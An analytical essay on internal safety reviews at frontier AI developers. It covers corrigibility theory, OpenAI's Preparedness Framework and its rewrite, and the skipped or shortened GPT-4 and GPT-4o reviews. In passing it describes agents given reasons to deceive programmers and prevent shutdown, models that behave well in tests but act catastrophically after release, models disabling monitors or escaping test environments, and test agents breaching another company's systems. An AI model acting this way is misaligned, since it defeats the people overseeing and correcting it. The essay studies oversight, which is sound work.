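# Internal safety checks at commercial AI labs: how they are designed and how they fail under pressure

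## What an internal safety check is and how pressure acts on it

An internal safety check is a review inside an AI developer that can approve, change, delay or stop a project on safety grounds. The companies that build the most capable AI models run these checks at several points between deciding to train a model and releasing it to customers. Employees carry out the review under rules their own company wrote, and management usually makes the final decision. Similarly, a bank's credit committee can refuse a loan that a salesperson wants to make, and a space agency holds a readiness review before a launch. In some AI safety checks, reviewers also assess whether people will still be able to stop and correct the model, a property researchers call corrigibility.

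### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies first train a model on large amounts of text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, gives an observer some indication of how the model reached its answer. A model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can pursue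 a goal over many steps with little human oversight.

An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how easily someone could misuse it. Developers set out in a safety framework which dangers they test for and what they must do if a test is positive. Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a capability threshold (a defined level of dangerous ability), the developer must add safeguards such as access limits, monitoring or tighter security. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. By then its staff may have used the model for weeks to write code and run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and a rule that applies only at release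 does not cover it.

### Corrigibility in an AI system

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the term "corrigible" its technical meaning in *Corrigibility*. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. It at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures or report the fault, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct any systems it builds.

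An agent that maximises some measure of success will usually score higher if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown whatever its goal. Soares and colleagues studied this problem using a shutdown button, and an example with invented numbers illustrates what they found. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for completing its task and 0 if it is shut down, and there is a one in two chance that its programmers will press the button. Its expected score is 5 points. If the agent can mislead the programmers, reducing the chance of a press to one in ten but its score for the task to 9, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 points. The agent therefore has a reason to deceive them.

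The programmers might respond by rewarding shutdown. If shutting down earns 20 points, the agent expects 15 points if it does nothing. If it gives up one point of its task reward to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, it expects 18.9. Neither trick raises the agent's expected score when shutdown is worth the same 10 points as the task. Soares and colleagues proved the general form of both failures and considered balancing the rewards this way as a fix, but they found no design that met all their conditions.

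Later work has narrowed the gap in theory. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) judged that earlier proposals only partly met the conditions, and proposed an agent with five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and the ordinary task last. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates. The paper tests the method in simple grid-shaped simulations and, through prompts, on language models. These settings are small and very different from a frontier model after months of reinforcement learning.

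Nayebi shows that a system can obey every shutdown command and still do more harm than good, because obedience helps only if someone gives the command. To prove that his agent benefits people, he has to assume what he calls vigilance, which means that the human overseer switches the system off whenever the available information suggests that stopping is better than continuing. This assumption matters for companies because the overseers at a frontier developer are employees with a launch date to meet.

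### From correctable systems to correctable companies

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models depends on the company in the same way. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the models, asks them not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on them, though it does not ask for "blind obedience". This mainly means accepting corrections made through Anthropic's official decision-making processes. Even if a model followed this guidance perfectly, the check would still fail if those processes never produced the order to stop.

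In everyday use, a corrigible person is someone who can accept correction or reform, while an incorrigible one does not adjust to criticism (Critch and Krueger, 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*). Critch and Krueger ask the reader to imagine an employee crafty enough to block every attempt at dismissal, through legal technicalities or by manipulating colleagues. A project can become impossible to end in the same way as it acquires a budget, a public date and powerful supporters. By extension, a company or project is corrigible if those responsible can still halt or reverse it.

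This extension is not settled usage, since AI researchers who write about corrigibility nearly always mean a property of the system. The wider sense does have an older precedent in David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who applied the word to decisions in 1980. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition: a decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and correct it at little cost. He wanted such decisions because of his "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology early in its life but do not yet know its harms, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the motor car, whose effect on air quality nobody could have forecast in 1908. One of his remedies, as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018)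 recounts, was to keep several technical options open and so avoid relying on any one of them.

An AI developer faces the same dilemma within months. Before training, it can cancel the model at little cost but can only guess what the model will do. After the evaluations, it knows far more, but it has already spent the money and briefed customers.

Croy objects that corrigibility is expensive and that nobody can say in advance how much of it to aim for. He argues that under time pressure, such as a rush to be first to market, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable. Product managers can make the same argument a week before a launch. Croy answers much of it himself by accepting that slower development and easier correction are worth the expense once people can reliably predict a danger. A positive evaluation is evidence for such a prediction, although its reliability depends on the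 test.

### The five parts of a check

A check needs a trigger, an event that starts the review, such as a planned release or the use of a certain amount of computing power. It also needs evidence, mainly evaluation results. Some developers assemble this evidence into a safety case, a written argument that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Someone must review the evidence, and someone, often a different person, must hold the decision right, the recognised authority to approve, pause or end the project. Finally, the check needs a way to enforce the decision, such as a lock on the software that publishes the model.

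Alder is an invented developer preparing to release a model in early 2026. Under its safety framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it breaks into a simulated company network without human help in more than 20% of attempts. Alder must then have a monitoring system running before it releases the model. Training ends on 2 February, and Alder's engineers start using the model for their own coding the same day. Evaluations begin on 23 February. The marketing department has announced a launch on 17 March. On 10 March, the test team reports 13 break-ins in 50 attempts, or 26%, and the monitoring system still needs four more weeks of work.

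If every part of the check works, the reviewers confirm on 12 March that the model has crossed the threshold. The executive with the decision right postpones the launch the next day. The release software stays locked until she signs, and the model comes out in April with its monitoring in place.

The trigger may already have failed, however. Alder's rule covers releases, so the company did not have to test the model on 2 February. For five weeks, its engineers ran the model inside the company's own network, even though the model can break into networks. Alder could also have described the model as an update to last year's version, and if the rule covers only new models, no review would have started.

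Evidence can mislead even when the testers are honest. Suppose Alder had resumed training after 23 February for another round of reinforcement learning. The testers would then have examined an older version, and the version Alder plans to launch might be better at break-ins. Or the testers might have given the agent poor tools, so it succeeded only 6 times in 50 and the reviewers saw a clean pass.

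The reviewers receive several hundred pages on Tuesday and must answer by Thursday. They report to the head of product, who sets their pay and whose bonus depends on meeting the 17 March deadline.

Suppose they recommend a delay anyway. If Alder's framework only lets them advise, the chief executive can overrule them without giving a reason. If it doesn't specify who decides, the launch probably goes ahead, because someone would have to act to postpone it.

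A decision to postpone can still fail if no one enforces it. Two large customers have had preview access since 1 March under separate contracts, and no one cuts them off. Or the chief executive approves the launch on condition that basic monitoring runs from the first day, but nobody checks that day. Some companies guard against this with internal audit, a unit independent of management that tells the board whether controls work. It is the last of the "three lines" in a common model of risk control.

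### How pressure acts

A shorter testing period is often enough to make Alder's check fail, even if nobody breaks a rule. Testing comes near the end of a project, so if training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have less time. Suppose they can make only 10 attempts instead of the planned 50. A model whose true success rate is 26% then has about an even chance of succeeding at most twice, which would keep it within the 20% limit. With 50 attempts, its chance of wrongly passing would be about one in five.

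Redefined thresholds are harder to spot because the people who propose them may have a valid argument. After the 10 March result, an engineer remarks that the simulated network had no security staff, who in a real company might have noticed the intruder. The criticism is fair, but it was equally fair in February, when no one made it, and no one would have made it in March if the model had failed. If Alder now decides that the threshold refers to "defended" networks, it has changed its rule after seeing the result.

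Dependence is a less visible form of pressure. Reviewers may rely on the launch team for pay, promotion or computing time, and they may also hold shares in the company. Even sincere reviewers can learn which findings cause them trouble, and they may soften those findings before anyone asks them to.

Warnings can lose their force through repetition. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had found damage to a seal as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the fault, concluded that there was a margin of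 safety, and classed it as an acceptable risk. They did the same when worse damage appeared on later flights. On the evening before the last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice.

Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation come to treat as normal something they once judged a fault by their own standards. She concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, not knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule as many had assumed, and that years of pressure over money and dates had shaped what everyone regarded as acceptable. AI developers face the same temptation whenever a model misbehaves slightly in tests, the company releases it with a written exception, and nothing happens. One uneventful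 release is weak evidence about a danger that might appear once in fifty releases, yet it makes the next exception easier to sign.

The remaining pressure comes from competitors. A developer may relax a rule because a rival has released a similar model without the same safeguard. This reasoning has some merit, because if the danger already exists, holding back loses sales and may protect nobody. But when several developers reason this way, they lower their safeguards to match the least careful among them. Someone also has to judge whether the rival's model is actually similar and lacks the safeguard, and that person works under the same deadline as everyone else.

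### Profit and company-written rules

Some critics conclude from all this that company-written rules are unreliable wherever they stand in the way of profit. They start from the cost of frontier models. Private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the pledges for Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, amount to $500 billion over four years. Only large investors and technology companies can supply such sums. They want a return, and they could take their money and chips elsewhere if a developer kept shelving finished products. A company founded for safety is in the same position, since it needs frontier models to attract researchers and funds. In either case, management wrote the safety framework and can rewrite it. These critics therefore expect a company to follow its framework when that requires little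 sacrifice, but not when the framework threatens an important launch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the critics' premise about incentives, noting that developers bear only part of the harm their risks could cause. But customers want products that work reliably, so a good deal of safety work pays for itself. Commercial incentives conflict most with safety where being first is worth a great deal and where most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

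Defenders of company rules reply that breaking them has consequences too. Journalists, customers and officials can hold a developer to a published framework, and a business that sells to banks and governments has to protect its reputation. Liability may matter more. If Alder launched on 17 March and its model then helped someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers would ask for the test report of 10 March, and a court could treat the company's disregard of its own rule as evidence of negligence. The threat of liability also gives a company a reason to write vaguer rules and fewer memos.

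Reputation and liability both depend on outsiders learning what happened, and they may never learn if Alder describes the result as "borderline" in its system card. Its staff would know, however. Skilled researchers are scarce, rivals want to hire them, and a developer that loses them will struggle to train its next model. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have shown they will take a public position by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). But signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to resign, and employees who own shares lose money when a launch is delayed.

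## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: who decides after a test

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to go ahead with a launch. A group of senior staff advises him after the tests, and the board of directors can reverse his decision. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets these rules. It replaced a first version from December 2023, and in August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the document again.

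### What the framework covers

The framework covers only "severe harm", by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or costs the economy at least several hundred billion dollars. Before a launch, OpenAI must test for three kinds of ability, called tracked categories. To be tracked, an ability must pose a danger that is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

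Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing way to cause severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it creates a way that has no precedent.

| Category | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
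| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security controls |

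A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The cybersecurity row includes a requirement for internal use because a model that can break out of its test environment or disable its monitors could undermine OpenAI's handling of every other risk.

Five more dangers are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. One of them, autonomous replication and adaptation, includes the ability to resist shutdown. This is the ability most directly opposed to corrigibility, so under version 2 it does not by itself delay a launch. If OpenAI finds it, the company plans to make it a tracked category.

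### From the test to the launch decision

Suppose OpenAI has trained a coding model that may be able to attack company networks, and wants to sell access to it in six weeks. Someone must first decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model meant for outside customers, as well as internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art. An update is covered if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in ability, so OpenAI, unlike the invented developer Alder, could not avoid a review simply by calling the model an update. The Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive, decides unclear cases.

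The testers then run automated evaluations. For each one, a score fixed in advance suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

The group weighs the score alongside other evidence, including how reliable the tests were, and may ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. It then determines whether the coding model has reached High. If it has, a second document, the Safeguards Report, must list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well these work and how much risk remains. The harms listed for the coding model would include a customer using it to break into a bank and the model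 itself attacking OpenAI's network.

The group can recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower access. Under the framework, it will "strive" to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible when two safeguards are equally effective, but it discourages the group from recommending a long delay when that is the only effective measure.

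The chief executive makes the final decision on every launch. He can overrule the group if it objects and accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group's participation, because OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by withholding its opinion. He appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Unlike a committee veto, this arrangement makes one identifiable person responsible for the result, but that person also has the most to explain to investors if the launch is delayed.

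The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the chief executive and may review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Version 2 of the framework does not require the chief executive to wait for the committee before a launch, and the committee's reports come from the management it oversees. If the board objects after a launch, OpenAI can still cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose files it has published.

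The committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. In September 2024 the company announced an independent committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the risk thresholds allowed it. Formally, the committee and the full board could therefore each veto the coding model after the chief executive approves it.

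Employees outside these bodies can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information. They can report a suspected breach but cannot stop the launch.

### Which duties are firm

Version 2 places several unconditional duties on OpenAI. It must run the automated evaluations on every covered model before release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. The company also promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for a major launch, though it may redact them.

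OpenAI will seek independent tests only if it judges that a launch warrants them and a suitable tester is available. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's close reading of version 2, contrasts this with the first version, which promised audits by independent third parties. The critic calls the new wording weaker but more honest because he or she believes OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

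The firmest duty is to have sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI does not define "sufficient." An appendix gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI says the list is not definitive. For the coding model, one reviewer might accept a monitor that catches 90% of simulated attacks, while another might insist on 99.9%. Version 2 sets no threshold that would show either to be wrong. If they disagree, the chief executive decides what is sufficient.

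The problem is more serious for misaligned models. The evidence OpenAI might accept includes testers trying to provoke harmful behaviour and finding little, or earlier models causing no trouble in use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a model could behave well in tests but take a catastrophic action so rarely that it happens only after release. The paper also praises version 2 for considering misaligned models inside the company at all, since the first version gave the subject one sentence.

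Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined the wording more systematically. They used a method from the study of designed objects that classifies objects by how strongly they push users towards an action. A speed bump, for example, pushes a driver to slow down more strongly than a sign does. They classified the framework's provisions for the chief executive, the advisory group and the board committee in this way, and compared the risks the framework covers with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk from the academic literature.

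Coggins and colleagues found that the framework contains requests throughout but no demands. Its requests for tests cover only a small minority of the 24 areas, and the chief executive controls who carries out the tests and with what resources. Its only outright prohibition is that the advisory group may not block a decision by management. They conclude that the text does not guarantee that any risk will be reduced.

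Part of this result follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues reason that the framework cannot compel anyone because it is physically just a PDF file, but the same is true of a bank's lending rules or a hospital's surgical checklist, which bind because someone enforces them. They also count it against the framework that Altman helps lead the board's committee, but they rely on the May 2024 announcement and miss the later change. Their finding about the chief executive is much harder to dismiss, because it rests on explicit wording in the company's own rules, which let him go ahead after his experts have advised against it.

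In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address new laws in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### What Critical requires during development

Most of the requirements at High take effect before a launch, while those at Critical apply during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release the model. At Critical, OpenAI commits in all three categories to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

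The halt is the strongest commitment in the document, but it lasts only until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard. OpenAI did not write that standard in 2025, and the company decides what it contains. A separate rule says that safeguards must then sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues, but the framework does not define "sufficiently".

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but version 2 was still in force when its Astra model came close. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, then confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Whether this followed the halt rule depends on whether controls written during those weeks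 count as the missing standard. Under a stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to stop all work on the model until the standard was complete.

### The clause about rivals

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguard requirements in an area where another developer has produced a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

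The trigger is wider than the company's public summary suggests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself says "develop or release". A model that a rival uses only internally could therefore qualify, though outsiders would find this very hard to confirm.

The conditions could allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they stop 95 of every 100 attempts to misuse the coding model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. The usual defence, that the danger already exists, holds here only if attackers know about the rival's model and can afford it.

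The last condition limits the damage, because a company that keeps the promise never becomes the least careful developer. The company also has to admit the change publicly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clause for these reasons but doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rivals. Coggins and colleagues think the clause makes the company more willing to deploy dangerous models when others do so, and they take it as support for the hypothesis that developers without outside regulation will race to the bottom.

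Other companies' models can influence safeguard decisions in a second way, which neither reading covers in much detail. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient in an ordinary review, it already considers the risk from those models and any public evidence of their safeguards. This step involves no public acknowledgement. OpenAI could accept a weaker safeguard for the coding model because a rival's product has raised the background risk, without ever formally invoking the clause.

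The demand for rigorous confirmation may also be hard to meet. In late 2026 OpenAI called for shared industry standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind others. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company complained that it has to make safety choices that put it at a disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If OpenAI cannot find out whether competitors apply comparable standards for pausing training, it will struggle to prove how one of them protects an unreleased model.

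### The board's power in November 2023

A board veto is only as strong as the board's ability to enforce it. OpenAI's board tested that ability on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

On paper, OpenAI's directors had almost complete control. OpenAI was a non-profit with a commercial subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company.

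Microsoft had money, computers and a need for AI researchers. It offered jobs to Altman and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned the day Altman was fired, and indicated that their colleagues could follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Many had financial as well as personal reasons, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. If the board had refused, it would have been left governing a company with hardly any staff. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

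The threat of losing skilled staff, which can restrain a careless developer, here protected the chief executive from the people who supervised him.

Coggins and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that the board cannot hold Altman to account. It is relevant, but the board was not vetoing a dangerous model when it dismissed him. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board had acted within its discretion and attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later disputed part of this account, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

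The directors also told employees very little about their reasons. A board that postponed the coding model for a month and attached the test report would be asking for far less, and many of the same employees might support it. If the chief executive refused or kept finding ways around the order, the board's last resort would be to dismiss him, and both sides would remember how the earlier dismissal ended. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* draws the bleakest conclusion and advises readers to assume that OpenAI does whatever its leadership wants.

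### The 2026 rewrite and the new safety requirements

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, less than four weeks after Altman's return. The framework created the Safety Advisory Group and a dedicated Preparedness team, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. Most of the framework still dated from 2023 when OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

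The announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gave two reasons: Astra might have reached Critical, and in July OpenAI's test agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both reasons concerned models that no customer had yet used, whereas most of version 2 is about launches. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations.

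Some new rules took effect ahead of the text. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for software that runs model-written code, and more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Automated monitors watch the most capable models as they train and use tools, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they oversee. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

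The monitoring rule reverses the default in version 2, under which the chief executive may launch even if the advisory group cannot decide. Under the monitoring rule, doubt leads to a stop, and the people who receive the alarm are expected to act on it themselves. A company can more easily give staff this authority over a training task, which they can restart the next day, than over a launch it has promised to customers.

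It is less clear who is carrying out the rewrite. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in July 2026 and described the move as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. If so, the company disbanded the team most familiar with the framework a month before it announced the revision.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

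The requirements became more definite in November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that might delay releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes them. A model now passes through three stages: research in sealed environments, practical work by employees, and use by outside customers. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. It has also introduced safety cases, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. The coding model would therefore need a review before OpenAI's own engineers could use it for their daily work, whereas Alder's check in the earlier example never started at that point.

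OpenAI has also built a faster way to enforce a stop. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off output from models used in research within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced version 2 by the end of November 2026. The November post makes the review between stages compulsory but is less definite about who checks the result. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee.

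## Three OpenAI releases: review skipped, shortened and overruled

OpenAI's safety reviews are older than its Preparedness Framework. From 2021 the company shared a review board with Microsoft, and in late 2022 Microsoft gave users in India an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it. In May 2024 OpenAI's staff tested GPT-4o in one week to meet a launch date their leaders had set. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o although some of its testers had doubts.

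### The India test of 2022

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint body was called the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described it in a paper for the British government, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) dates to 26 October 2023. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that met one went to the board before it was first released or used in a product. Staff prepared a file on the model's risks and how they had measured and reduced them. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. Microsoft said the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

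Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division until April 2024, told the New York Times two months after he left that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 (Roose, 2024). He said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did not have the board's approval. The board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

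Microsoft denied this at first. In the original version of the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discounted the allegation because of this denial. Microsoft then looked again and reversed itself. Shaw now said Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a trial with a limited group of users, that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

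There had been public signs of the trial since 2023. Fortune (2023) traced complaints about a chatbot called Sydney, apparently from users in India and Indonesia, to November 2022, months before it became famous for declaring its love to Roose. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". This may explain how the trial missed its review. If Microsoft added GPT-4 to a chatbot test that was already running, its engineers could easily have seen the change as another adjustment and not as the model's first release.

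It is unclear which thresholds applied in 2022. Microsoft's description of them dates from a year later, and Shaw's mention of a predecessor body is hard to reconcile with a board whose processes went back to 2021. But Shaw did not claim in his second statement that the trial had been exempt.

The later approval does little to repair the omission, because reviewers can no longer keep an untested model away from the public once a trial is running. They can only accept the trial or end it, and ending it means admitting that it should not have started. OpenAI's reviewers would also have had to confront Microsoft, which supplied the company's money and computers. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it was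 put into Bing. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 anyway.

OpenAI's directors learned of the trial by accident. According to a New Yorker profile of Altman, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter "just was kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the incident was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The India test blurs the distinction the law firm later drew between a breakdown of trust and a concern about product safety, because the directors' grievance was that nobody had told them about a missed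 safety review.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another dispute over whether a model had to go before the board. In a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, shown in court in May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from board review. TechYes (2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No". This is one executive's recollection, and she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". But she was under oath and senior enough to have known the procedure, and her testimony concerns the same weak point, the decision on whether a review is needed.

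OpenAI replied to Kokotajlo's group in general terms in 2024. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and that employees could raise concerns through channels such as an anonymous hotline.

### One week for GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had its own written procedure, the Preparedness Framework, first published five months earlier. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the framework. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

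The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests, according to three people familiar with the launch. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the Post a more favourable account. He had realised in April that time would be short and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His colleagues rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they could start as soon as the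 model arrived. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

He thought the week was long enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing was "squeezed" and said the team later agreed not to work that way again. Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

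Both sides therefore accept that the tests took a week but disagree on whether that was enough. The party is weaker evidence than it seems, because employees expected GPT-4o to pass and the company would naturally have planned a celebration. The Post's sources did not describe any dangerous ability that the tests had missed.

The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour because it made a bad test result much less disruptive. The company could have kept its launch date and its party by releasing the older version, so testers who found a problem would not have had to stop the whole launch. But the plan depended on the tests finding the problem within the week. If the testers had no time to follow up an odd result, nothing would have triggered the plan. The advisory group might have noticed what the testers missed, but it was short of time as well.

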